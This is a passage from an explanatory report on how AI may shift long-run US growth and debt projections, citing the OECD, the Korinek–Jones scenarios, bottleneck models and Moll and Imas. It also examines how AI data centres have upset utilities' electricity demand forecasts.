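Economists at the OECD were more optimistic. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) assumes that AI makes people 30% more productive at the tasks it helps with, an average of the most precise experimental results. It then varies how fast companies adopt AI. If AI spreads as slowly as electricity did, about 30% of American companies will use it in their core business by 2034. If it spreads as fast as mobile phones did, about 60% will. For the United States and Britain, AI adds between 0.4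 and 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity, or output per worker. The faster paths also assume better AI software, so adoption explains only part of that range. For Italy and Japan, which have less finance and software and more manufacturing, the range is 0.2 to 0.8 points. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026), which covers 65 American industries, estimates that AI adds up to 0.9 points a year to total factor productivity.

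Cunningham's compilation has 14 estimates, ranging from 0.07 to 30 percentage points of extra growth a year. They are not strictly comparable, since some measure productivity and others GDP, and several cover only Europe. Ten are 1.5 points or less. The two largest, 18 and 30 points, come from models in which AI eventually automates most or all work, so they mainly describe superhuman AI.

The estimate of 30 points comes from GATE, a model built at Epoch AI. It simulates a planner who invests whatever is best for the average household in the long run, which in 2025 would have meant putting about $25 trillion into AI. Ege Erdil, its lead author, does not expect 30% growth over the next ten years. GATE is still relevant to moderate AI, because growth in the model accelerates long before automation is complete. Cunningham quotes one result in which the economy grows 12% a year when AI has automated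 only 40% of tasks.

Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how fast it will arrive, so different guesses about how good AI will become probably explain only part of this wide range.

### Whether the extra growth lasts

A technology can make an economy richer once or make it grow faster permanently. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) use the light bulb as an example of a one-time gain. Productivity grew faster while people were installing light bulbs, and once everyone had them, it stayed higher but light bulbs no longer increased it. Other technologies have longer-lived effects, including those that help people make further discoveries, which the microscope in the paper's subtitle represents. Baily and colleagues regard AI's effect on innovation as a crucial open question.

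Most of the lower estimates assume that AI boosts growth only temporarily, while companies are adopting it. In Arnon's projection, AI's contribution to annual growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032 and then fades to less than 0.04, because companies run out of tasks worth automating. The economy is nearly 3% larger in 2055 than it would be without AI, and 3.7% larger in 2075. Arnon leaves out any effect on innovation, noting that it could be positive or negative. Aghion and Bunel also leave it out, which is why Aghion and colleagues call their median estimate a lower bound.

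A 2023 estimate by Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek, summarised by Cunningham, shows how much difference innovation could make. They supposed that AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive and that cognitive work is 60% of the economy, which gives a one-time gain of 18% spread over ten years. They also assumed, rather than estimated, that more productive researchers would invent enough to add one percentage point to annual growth. Output then nearly doubles in twenty years, compared with a rise of 33% in their baseline.

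Suppose a forecaster thinks AI is equally likely to add 0.1 or 1.3 percentage points to annual growth. The lower figure is Acemoglu's estimate, as Filippucci and colleagues express it in terms of labour productivity, and the higher is the top of their own range. Being unsure between the two adds a standard deviation of 0.6 points to the forecaster's existing uncertainty about growth. By the derivation above, if the extra growth stops after ten years, the spread for output in thirty years rises from 18.6 to 19.5 log points, which is only 5% wider. If it continues for all thirty years, the spread rises to 25.9 log points, which is 39% wider.

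Estimates of AI's effect on growth over the next decade could differ more than tenfold without making a forecast for 2056 much less reliable, as long as the effect is temporary. A forecaster would therefore learn more from evidence on whether the effect lasts than from a better count of the tasks exposed to AI.

### Korinek and Jones's model

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent attempt to put these disagreements into one framework. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published it. The paper's economic model runs only to 2030, mainly because it leaves out robots, and the three scenarios have no probabilities attached.

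It starts by dividing the economy's work into tasks, such as reviewing contracts, and each task into instances, such as reviewing one contract. AI affects only cognitive occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62.4% of American workers. Three numbers then determine the effect on productivity. The reach of AI, *m*, is the share of the economy's tasks that it affects. Its use, *d*, is the share of instances of those tasks that people or companies actually do with AI. The gain, *a*, is the productivity improvement on each of those instances, in logarithms. For small changes,

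rise in total factor productivity ≈ 0.6 × *m* × *d* × *a*

where 0.6 is labour's share of national income. In the substantial scenario for 2030 this gives 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3%.

GDP rises by more than that, because cheaper ways of doing work encourage investment in computers and other capital. In the substantial scenario, the capital stock in 2030 is 13.8% larger than it would be without AI. Capital earns about 40% of income, so this adds roughly another 5% to GDP, for a total increase of 8.3%.

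Some uses of AI help workers and others replace them. People who lose cognitive jobs have to look for work in occupations such as nursing or construction, which takes time. Unemployment depends on how many people have to change occupations and how hard they find it.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Share of tasks within AI's reach | 20% | 30% | 50% |
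| Share of those that AI is used for | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on each | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| **Results for 2030** | | | |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth in the final year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Workers' share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
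| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The modest and extreme scenarios differ so much mostly because their inputs are multiplied together. In the extreme scenario, AI's reach is 2.5 times as large, its use is three times as large, and the logarithmic gain is about 2.7 times as large. Together these make a factor of about 20, and GDP differs by roughly the same factor. Someone who is moderately unsure about each input will therefore be very unsure about the result.

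The results also depend on how readily investors supply more capital when returns rise, which has nothing to do with AI's abilities. GDP in the extreme scenario is 21% higher than without AI if investors supply little extra capital, and 43% higher if they supply as much as anyone wants at the usual return.

A forecaster who predicted GDP correctly could still get the debt wrong. In the extreme scenario, workers' total income in 2030 is only 0.5% higher than it would have been without AI, while income from capital is 81% higher. A government that taxes wages more heavily than profits would collect much less than a forecaster would expect from the size of the economy.

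Korinek and colleagues start all three scenarios from the same measurements. They put AI's reach in mid-2026 at about 14% of tasks, based on how people used Claude at work, and set its use at 10% of instances, based on Census Bureau surveys. The scenarios hardly differ until after 2027, so the growth figures available so far are compatible with any of them. American adults also differed widely enough that, when their answers were put into the model, the middle half implied that AI would make GDP in 2030 anywhere from 3% to 19% higher.

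The model is of very little use for judging whether the extra growth lasts. Research receives a fixed share of GDP, so it grows when AI makes the economy larger. But new ideas become harder to find as old ones accumulate, much as Hanson argued in 1998 about improvements to a mind. In the extreme scenario, the increase in research would eventually raise the stock of ideas by 10%, but this takes decades, and the stock is only 0.6% larger by 2030. Korinek and colleagues call this effect a lower bound because new ideas in the model do not lead to better AI. Any improvement that AI makes to itself has to be included in the assumed gain per task. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a companion page, reports that more than one outside economist thought the model might understate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

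### Whether the extreme scenario needs superhuman AI

Cognitive work makes up only 62.4% of all tasks, so the half of all tasks that AI can help with or take over in the extreme scenario equals about 80% of cognitive work. AI actually does a little under half of cognitive work in that scenario. Since 80% is still short of nearly all, the extreme scenario describes moderate AI when judged only by the share of cognitive work AI can help with or take over, though it is close to the limit.

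Anthropic describes the extreme scenario in stronger terms, as one where AI is more productive than people at "the vast majority of knowledge-work tasks", and says it would probably require self-improving AI. That is because AI's reach would have to grow from 14% of tasks to 50% in three and a half years. A system that improved that fast would be unlikely to stop at 80% of cognitive work, so if the scenario did happen by 2030, it would probably be a brief stage on the way to superhuman AI. Some of the economists who reviewed the model thought it was better read as a thought experiment.

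Over thirty years, AI could have the same effect as in the extreme scenario without that speed. In the model, reach and use affect the economy only through their product, so AI that can do fewer tasks has the same effect if people use it proportionally more. Suppose AI can never do more than 60% of cognitive work, which is 37.5% of all tasks, but people come to use it for 80% of that. AI then does 30% of the economy's tasks, as in the extreme scenario. Such heavy use is very unlikely by 2030 but more plausible by 2056, although Arnon points out that the adoption of earlier technologies at work slowed sharply after about ten years, when 40% to 50% of workers were using them.

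The gain per task is the harder assumption to defend for moderate AI. Korinek and colleagues took their starting values of 0.30 to 0.45 from field trials and leading companies. The extreme scenario requires 0.80, meaning that AI more than doubles productivity on the tasks it does. An estimate from people's conversations with Claude is 1.6, but people may mostly bring Claude the tasks it does well. If the gain stayed at 0.45, AI that did 30% of all tasks would raise total factor productivity by about 8%, compared with 13% in the extreme scenario.

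Spread over thirty years, the full 32.4% amounts to about 0.9 percentage points of extra growth a year, which is within the OECD range and a little more than the difference between 1.7% and 2.5%. The economy would grow by about 3% a year instead of 2%, a rate the United States has reached in many years. A debt projection for 2056 could therefore be wrong about GDP by as much as the extreme scenario implies, without superhuman AI and without growth in any single year looking unusual.

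## Why long-run growth stayed steady through earlier technologies

Earlier technologies also had decades to speed up the American economy, but the average growth rate hardly changed. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) puts it at roughly 2% a year for 150 years, a period that included the spread of electric power, cars, computers and the internet. At that rate, income per person doubles every 35 years and grows about 19-fold over the whole period. A chart reproduced in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) shows income per person falling below the 2% line in the Great Depression, rebounding during the Second World War and otherwise staying near the line. Someone in 1900 who extended the line for a century, without knowing about the transistor, would have predicted that Americans in 2000 would be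 about seven times as rich, and would have been nearly right.

If AI is like earlier technologies, long-range economic forecasts may remain reliable, as they did through those technologies. New technologies spread slowly, the work they cannot do limits overall growth, and people spend a smaller share of their income on whatever becomes cheaper.

### Decades between invention and use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply the history of slow adoption to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish four stages: researchers invent new methods, such as language models; companies build products with them; individuals decide to use those products; and organisations and laws change, more slowly, in ways that let the whole economy benefit. Each stage has its own speed limit, so they expect AI to take decades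 to transform the economy, even if its abilities improve quickly.

Factory electrification is the usual example of a technology whose large gains came slowly. Electric motors at first brought factories little advantage, according to an article from the technology publisher O'Reilly. Owners had replaced one big steam engine with one big motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The large gains came decades later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work.

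AI reaches users far faster than electricity did, because a company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight. But people can have access to AI and still use it for little of their work. Early figures in Narayanan's slides for the World Bank show that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Use has grown since, though the scenarios for 2030 described above still start by assuming that in mid-2026 people used AI for only a tenth of the work it could be used for.

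Slow diffusion makes each year's change smaller, but it also makes the timing hard to predict. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that people's habits change slowly but predictably, whereas institutional reform is much more uncertain. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks. If AI will eventually add one percentage point to annual growth, a forecaster who misjudges the starting date by ten years will be wrong about final output by about 10%.

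### Why a nearly free task raises output only so far

People have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, Charles Jones points out, but they are not 100 million times as productive. A computer speeds up only part of their work, and the rest becomes a bottleneck. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put this into a formula. With two tasks, total output is

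*Y* = (*Y*₁^((*σ*−1)/*σ*) + *Y*₂^((*σ*−1)/*σ*))^(*σ*/(*σ*−1))

where *Y*₁ and *Y*₂ are the amounts of each task. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of the other. Jones and Tonetti set it below 1, which makes every task essential. If *σ* is one half, the formula becomes

*Y* = 1 / (1/*Y*₁ + 1/*Y*₂)

Suppose a drug company designs molecules and tests them in patients. AI keeps making design cheaper, while the amount of testing stays at 100 units.

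| Design | Testing | Total output | Design's share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 200 | 100 | 67 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 91 | 9% |
| Unlimited | 100 | 100 | Close to 0% |

Even unlimited free design only doubles the company's output. If the designers, who were half the staff, retrain as testers and double the testing, output can rise to at most 200, four times the original. The limit is lower when the tasks are harder to substitute for each other. With *σ* at 0.2, the value that Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) gives for Jones's model, unlimited free design raises output by 19% without the retraining and by 138% with it.

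A ceiling like this rules out endless acceleration but can still allow a large forecasting error. If output quadruples over thirty years, it grows 4.7% a year. This case is extreme because half of all work becomes free. If design had been only 10% of the company's costs, making it free would have raised output by 23% after retraining (with *σ* at one half), or about 0.7% a year over thirty years.

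Jones and Tonetti simulated future growth in two ways. If AI takes over tasks in the same pattern as past machines, growth accelerates for at least fifty years but reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, where automation was unusually fast, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060, but only when machines take over the last tasks that depend on people. The acceleration is slow in both cases, but the simulated economies are very different by the late 2050s, so a forecaster has to decide which pattern AI will follow.

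The blog Bayesian Investor disputes the slower pattern and predicts growth of at least 30% a year, arguing that automation will come sooner than Jones projects. Jones's projection extends a century-long trend in which machines take over about 2% of the remaining human tasks each year. At that rate, people would still do 55% of today's human tasks in thirty years.

Past forecasters have been poor at predicting which tasks would still need humans. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, cites an influential 2013 paper by Frey and Osborne, which held that computers could do only what a programmer could specify in advance. Language models soon proved this wrong. A 2016 table of what AI could and could not do left out programming, mathematics and answering questions. Some tasks may well remain bottlenecks, but these mistakes are a reason to doubt anyone who names them decades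 ahead.

### Spending moves to what improves least

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol observed that some work hardly becomes more productive. Playing a string quartet takes four musicians as long as it did two centuries ago. Musicians' pay still has to keep up with factory pay, or few people would become musicians, so concerts grow more expensive compared with manufactured goods. If people keep going to concerts, a growing share of their spending goes to the work whose productivity improves least.

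When design takes half of the drug company's spending, 10% more design raises output by 4.8%. Once design is ten times as abundant and takes 9% of spending, another 10% raises output by only 0.8%. A technology therefore adds less to growth the more it has already improved. Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* quotes the economist Ben Jones as writing that the better technologies get, "the more we are left struggling with what those technologies don't do".

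Baumol's effect depends on people not buying much more of whatever becomes cheap. If total spending on AI's services rose even as their price fell, those services would count for more in overall growth each year, and the effect would no longer damp growth.

### Moll and Imas on double-digit growth

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) consider annual growth above 10% "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years, even though they expect AI's abilities to keep exploding. They think 4% to 5% is a much more reasonable baseline. They are arguing against predictions common in the AI industry, such as the suggestion by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that growth could reach 10% to 15% a year.

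They recommend asking how rich a country will be before working out the growth rate. Becoming twice as rich in 15 years takes only 4.7% growth a year. Growth of 16.6% a year would make a country ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. Since growth is about 2% now and would rise gradually, it would have to exceed 16.6% in later years to average that rate.

Moll and Imas accept that economic theory allows an explosion. In a textbook model, giving more machines to the same number of workers brings smaller and smaller gains. If the machines can replace the workers, those diminishing returns weaken or vanish, and innocent-looking inputs can produce explosive growth. But in practice, they argue, five conditions would all have to hold:

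- Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what machines produce, rather than on personal services, scarce materials or anything else that still needs human work.
- Somebody buys the extra output, and companies invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much economic value.
- AI automates research, and technology itself improves explosively.

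If each of the five conditions had an independent 70% chance (an invented figure), all five would hold only 17% of the time. The true chance could be higher, because the conditions are probably not independent: an AI that could automate research could automate much else. The argument is stronger for moderate AI, because people would still be better at much cognitive work, which makes fast automation of the whole economy hard to imagine.

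Moll and Imas have bet that American output per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. They are more likely to win the bet than to be right in their argument, because they would win even if growth reached 14%, and the bet ends well before the 15 years their argument covers.

Even Moll and Imas's own figure of 4% to 5% annual growth would make official baselines unreliable. After 15 years, the economy would be 40% to 61% larger than under the typical baseline of 1.7%. If growth then returned to normal and nothing else changed, federal debt in 2056 would be between 108% and 125% of GDP instead of 175%. In the earlier example of how growth uncertainty builds up, before any allowance for AI, even the 4% path would be three standard deviations above the central forecast after 15 years, roughly a one-in-a-thousand event. Moll and Imas stress that the uncertainty is enormous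 and that they are not making a forecast, but a forecaster who shares their scepticism about explosive growth still has no reason to leave the baseline unchanged.

### "Normal" does not mean predictable

Narayanan and Kapoor still hold that society will change slowly, but they have added conditions. They had attributed the feeling that AI was spreading unusually fast to a cognitive bias. In September 2025 they withdrew that claim and accepted that instant release had removed a real delay, though they thought this made diffusion only slightly faster. They also acknowledged that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI came to improve itself by automating AI research. In that case, they expected to be completely rather than slightly wrong.

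By July 2026 the condition had become part of the thesis. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the framework was correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and named self-improving AI as the main candidate. Narayanan added that no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation that will measure progress towards self-improvement. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, and they expect people and organisations to set the pace of change.

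They also want to loosen some bottlenecks. Clinical trials may limit how fast AI can deliver new drugs, for example, so they ask how regulators could speed up drug testing. In the drug company example, this would raise the 100 units of testing. A forecaster who counts on bottlenecks to keep growth steady is therefore also predicting that such reforms will fail or take a long time.

This is not a defence of long-range forecasts about society. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that AI's social effects in three to five years were "anyone's guess", even if its abilities stopped improving. AI companions had surprised most observers, while the election manipulation that many people had predicted had not happened. They noted that a 2021 essay by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, "What 2026 looks like", was remarkably accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about the direction of its social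 effects. They decline to describe 2035 or 2045 when asked. They argue that at the start of the Industrial Revolution, it would have been useful to think about an industrial world but futile to try to predict electricity.

### What the 2% line leaves out

The American record starts around 1870, after the Industrial Revolution had changed the trend. According to *Eureka all day long*, an article on AI and growth, world output grew by 0.5% a year between 1700 and 1820, five times the earlier rate. Growth reached 1.9% by the end of the nineteenth century and averaged 2.8% in the twentieth. A forecaster in 1700 who extended the old rate to 1820 would have predicted that output would rise by 13%, but it rose by about 82%.

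*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) offers a reason why growth accelerated for 10,000 years and then steadied in the richest countries. More output once supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. This loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. AI could restart it if societies could turn extra output into extra AI workers. As long as some essential tasks still need people, AI would only partly restore the loop, so moderate AI could speed up growth but probably not make it explode.

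In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about explosive growth in Asterisk, the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu calls acceleration "something of a historical norm". Besiroglu also notes that many countries have grown by more than 10% a year while catching up with richer ones. Their growth shows that an economy can expand that fast, but these countries were mostly copying existing technologies.

Growth also rose above the 2% trend in some shorter bursts. Cunningham quotes a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI would add about 1.5 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth, roughly the boost that followed the electric motor and the personal computer. After ten years, that would make an economy 16% larger than it would otherwise have been. Earlier boosts faded and are hard to see on the 150-year chart, but a forecaster looking ten or twenty years ahead could have missed one entirely.

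Steady growth may also have depended on new technologies arriving regularly. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950, total factor productivity in American business would have grown 87% less by 2023. This figure is uncertain because they relied on ChatGPT to identify which tasks machines took over each year, a measurement they themselves call "heroic". A Princeton summary (2026) of an earlier version attributed only around half of past growth to automation. Even that share would mean that the 2% trend depended on machines continuing to take over new tasks.

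AI may then keep growth at 2% rather than raise it. A forecaster who adds AI's effect to the old trend could count the same progress twice. If AI disappoints and no other technology takes its place, growth could fall below that trend. The steady record therefore gives forecasters a reason to widen their intervals downwards as well as upwards.

### Steady totals, unstable parts

Bottlenecks and Baumol's effect steady total growth partly by moving money and people within the economy. When design becomes ten times as abundant in the drug company, total output rises by 82%, but spending on design falls by two-thirds. A forecast of designers' pay would then be wrong, even though a forecast of modest growth for the company might still hold.

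Occupations, businesses and cities also rose and fell while American income stayed on its 2% growth trend. Elevator operators and typists largely disappeared. *Rebalancing AI* (Acemoğlu and Johnson, 2023) lists network engineers, software programmers and MRI radiologists among the fast-growing occupations that did not exist 80 years ago. Assembly lines created new design, technical and clerical work, and cars put most carriage makers out of business. Detroit grew from about 286,000 people in 1900 to 1.85 million in 1950, then shrank to 639,000 by 2020.

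The damping therefore best protects forecasts of national output about ten years ahead, when much of the reorganisation around AI would still be unfinished, and forecasts that rule out growth above 10%. It protects thirty-year projections of GDP or debt less, because a modest but lasting boost can add up to a large error. It barely protects forecasts about particular occupations, companies or places. A national government can tax growing industries as others shrink, but a city that has borrowed against thirty years of taxes from one industry may be unable to replace that revenue.

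## How AI upset forecasts of electricity demand

AI has changed official forecasts of national output only slightly, but has already upset forecasts of how much electricity Americans will use. Power stations and transmission lines take years to build and last for decades, so the companies that build them have to forecast demand ten or twenty years ahead. Those forecasts changed abruptly after 2021, largely because technology companies began building very large data centres for AI.

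### Half a million homes or one data centre

Utilities long planned around a fairly predictable relationship between electricity demand, population, economic activity and weather, as Tumilowicz (2026), in *When Commercial Demand Takes the Lead*, describes. They estimate it by regression, a method that finds the weights that best fit past data. In simplified form,

peak demand = *a* + *b* × households + *c* × economic output + *d* × temperature + error

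Planners care most about the peak, the highest demand in any hour of the year, because the grid has to be able to meet it. To forecast the peak in 2036, they put forecasts of households and output into the formula and test it under different weather. PJM, which runs the grid for 67 million people between Chicago and the Atlantic coast, still forecasts most demand roughly this way. For its January 2026 forecast, PJM (2026) fitted its models to about ten years of data, took its economic outlook from Moody's Analytics and ran the models on 403 variations of the weather from 1994 to 2024.

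The method works well for large numbers of small customers. If half a million homes each use 2 kilowatts at the peak, together they need 1,000 megawatts, or one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. If each home's use varies independently with a standard deviation of 1 kilowatt, the total has a standard deviation of only √500,000 ≈ 707 kilowatts, less than a thousandth of demand. Homes all switch on their air conditioning on the same hot day, but the temperature term accounts for that.

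Now suppose a single data centre would need the same 1,000 megawatts and has an even chance of opening. Its expected demand is 500 megawatts, with a standard deviation of 500 megawatts. For ten such projects, the standard deviation is about a third of the expected total if their chances are independent. If all ten depend on whether AI companies keep spending, so that either all open or none do, the standard deviation equals the expected total.

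These sizes are realistic. The average American data centre in operation draws 30 to 60 megawatts, but the average size of proposed ones doubled from 150 to 300 megawatts between 2023 and 2024, according to the consultancy Grid Strategies' report *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running* (Wilson, Meyer and colleagues, 2025). E3's *Forecasting Large Loads in the Age of AI and Data Centers* (2025) adds that developers can move, delay or withdraw such projects faster than utilities can revise their plans.

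Regression also requires past data. In *Forecasting for Large Loads*, a report for the Energy Systems Integration Group, Wilson and Meyer (2025) found that demand from data centres does not follow population or economic growth, and that few utilities have enough past data to model it separately. Dominion Energy in Virginia is an exception, with more than eleven years of records and a separate statistical model for each of its seven largest data-centre customers. But its records mostly cover smaller buildings than the ones developers now propose.

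Utilities have to act on forecasts of demand because a data centre takes one or two years to build, while a new power station takes about five years to connect and a large transmission line takes six to ten.

### Five years of revisions

Utilities file forecasts with the federal energy regulator, FERC, and Grid Strategies adds them up. The table shows the growth utilities expected in the national summer peak between 2025 and 2030, alongside PJM's forecasts of annual growth in its own summer peak over the following ten years.

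| Year of forecast | US peak growth, 2025 to 2030 | PJM peak growth per year, next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | | 0.3% |
| 2022 | 24 GW | 0.4% |
| 2023 | 38 GW | |
| 2024 | 64 GW | 1.7% |
| 2025 | 166 GW | 3.1% |
| 2026 | | 3.6% |

Published figures for the growth forecast in 2024 range from 64 to 128 gigawatts because they cover different years and only some include updates announced after the forecasts were filed. *Strategic Industries Surging* (Wilson, Zimmerman and Gramlich, 2024) measured growth from 2024 to 2029. The filings came to 66 or 67 gigawatts, depending on rounding, and updates that utilities had since announced added another 61, for a total of 127 or 128. A year later, Grid Strategies used the 2024 filings without the updates and measured growth from 2025 to 2030, which gave 64.

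However, its 2025 figure includes 16 gigawatts of updates. Filings alone rose from 64 to 150 gigawatts, while filings with updates rose from 128 to 166, so much of the apparent jump in 2025 had already happened in 2024. In 2026, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the utilities, also raised its projected range for data centres' electricity use in 2030 by about 60%.

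PJM (2021) forecast a summer peak of 154.7 gigawatts in 2036. Five years later, PJM expected 222.1 gigawatts for the same summer, 44% more. The 2021 forecast included an adjustment for data centres being built in Virginia. It also used 351 weather scenarios but only one economic forecast, and past weather could not have indicated that technology companies would multiply their spending.

PJM's 2026 forecast raised the long-range figures but lowered those for every year through 2032. The forecast peak for 2028 fell by 4.4 gigawatts, or 2.6%, partly because of lower forecasts for electric vehicles and the economy. PJM had also begun to count data centres in the near-term years only if they had firm commitments, such as a construction contract, and to discount less certain projects in later years. Two months earlier, Wilson and colleagues had expected PJM to revise its forecast upwards, perhaps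 by as much as 27 gigawatts for 2030.

Forecasters were still changing their methods in late 2026. PJM had asked the consultancy Charles River Associates for an independent data-centre forecast covering 2027 to 2047, and Stover and Patria (2026) presented the forecast's design in August. PJM's own final adjustments for large customers were due in November or December (Mooney, 2026, *Large Load Adjustment Request Timeline*). In November, Utility Dive's *Utilities seek PJM, MISO market changes* (2026) reported that the Arizona utility APS expected its sales to double by 2041. That would take growth of 4.7% a year for fifteen years.

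### Demand that has already arrived

Some of the new demand is real. In a May 2026 accuracy report, PJM (2026) compared its forecast of demand from large new customers, mostly data centres, with what they used in July 2025. In the four zones with figures for both, PJM had forecast 7,566 megawatts and the customers used 8,167, or 8% more. This comparison tests a forecast made only about six months ahead.

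Electricity demand has also set records in Texas, where weekly average peaks stayed above a 2023 record for six weeks in the summer of 2026, according to *ERCOT load continues to reach record highs* (DiGangi, 2026). Heat and population growth also raise demand in Texas, so data centres were not necessarily the main cause.

National growth has been much slower than the utilities' forecasts imply. Together, the utilities expected electricity use to grow by 5.7% a year from 2025 to 2030. Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026) reports that the federal Energy Information Administration expects growth of 2.2% in 2026 and 1.6% in 2027. If the agency is right, use would have to grow by about 8.3% a year from 2028 to 2030 to reach the utilities' total. US electricity use has not grown that fast over a whole decade since the 1950s.

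Shortages could limit electricity use even if customers want more power. *Texas hits new peak demand record, but supply constraints will limit growth* (Wilden, 2026) cites an Ascend Analytics estimate that more than 80% of the large new customers seeking connections in Texas will not have matching generation by 2030. *PJM to ratchet down projected AI power demand for eastern US* (E&E News) reports that PJM has asked for evidence that developers can build on schedule despite shortages of chips and electronics. To account for these bottlenecks, forecasters have to predict how quickly manufacturers can produce chips, turbines and transformers.

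### Requests for data centres that nobody builds

A developer who wants one data centre may apply to several utilities and build wherever power is available soonest. For this reason, CSIS's *Strategic Perspectives on U.S. Electric Demand Growth* recommends some scepticism about utilities' figures. Altoona Mirror's *Pa. power load growth forecast drops slightly* (2026) calls the duplicates "ghost projects". Developers rarely tell a utility about their alternative sites, so several utilities may each plan for the same data centre.

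Even genuine projects often arrive late or use less power than the developer requested. Wilson and Meyer report figures from ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, showing that 55.4% of the large projects due to be in service in 2024 were running by February 2025. Data centres due between 2022 and 2024 drew only 49.8% of the power they had requested. If both rates applied to the same projects, 1,000 megawatts of requests would produce about 276 megawatts of demand. Long-run demand would probably be higher, because some of the projects not yet running were merely late and some data centres were still installing equipment.

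Forecasters already heavily discount developers' requests for power. Developers have asked for several hundred gigawatts nationally, far more than the 166 in the forecasts, and ERCOT alone removed 62 gigawatts from the figures its utilities submitted for 2030. It is hard to know whether these discounts are large enough. Wilson and colleagues compared the roughly 90 gigawatts of data-centre growth in utility forecasts with outside estimates, including one of 65 gigawatts based on expected chip shipments. They concluded that utilities were probably overstating that growth by about 25 gigawatts.

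The chip estimate dates from mid-2024, so it may be too low. But even if utilities cut the full 25 gigawatts from their forecast, they would still expect 141 gigawatts of growth, nearly six times their 2022 forecast. Duplicate requests can therefore explain only a small part of the revision, unless the outside estimates are also far too high.

### Load factors, chips and votes

A customer's load factor is its average use divided by its peak use. The national forecasts add 1,394 terawatt-hours of annual use by 2030, an average of 159 gigawatts, and 166 gigawatts of peak demand, which implies a load factor of 96%. Large data centres in Dominion's territory had a load factor of 82% in 2024. Wilson and colleagues call load factors close to 100% unrealistic and suspect that some forecasters assume them. Electric heating may also partly explain the 96% figure, because it raises annual use without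 raising the summer peak.

This error affects annual energy use more than peak demand. Even if forecasters had assumed 100% instead of 82% for all 90 gigawatts of data centres, they would have overstated annual use by only about 142 terawatt-hours, roughly a tenth of the forecast growth. The mistake could still lead a utility to build the wrong kind of power station, because a plant that runs all year and one that runs only at the peak have very different costs.

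More efficient equipment could reduce demand. A data centre uses power for cooling and other overheads as well as computing, and the industry average is more than 1.5 watts in total for every watt of computing. Cutting this to 1.2 would save 20% or more for the same amount of computing, but according to Wilson, Zimmerman and Gramlich the average has not improved since 2021. Chips themselves also do more work per watt with each generation. The effect on demand depends on how much more computing people buy when it becomes cheaper:

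electricity use = amount of computing × electricity per unit of computing

If chips need half as much electricity for the same work and people respond by doing three times as much computing, electricity use rises by 50%. The investment bank Barclays, which the same report cites, thinks greater efficiency may lead only to more computing. A twenty-year forecast therefore depends on how efficient chips will become and how much people will use AI, and planners have little evidence on either.

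Voters can also stop projects that customers want and utilities could supply. On November 3, 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centres, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents elsewhere objected to utility bills, water use and air pollution.

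A developer that loses a vote in one town may build in the next, especially if it has already applied to several utilities. The votes therefore make local forecasts less reliable than national ones. National demand would also fall short of forecasts if enough places refused, but the measures are too recent to show where the blocked projects will go.

### The Washington nuclear plants

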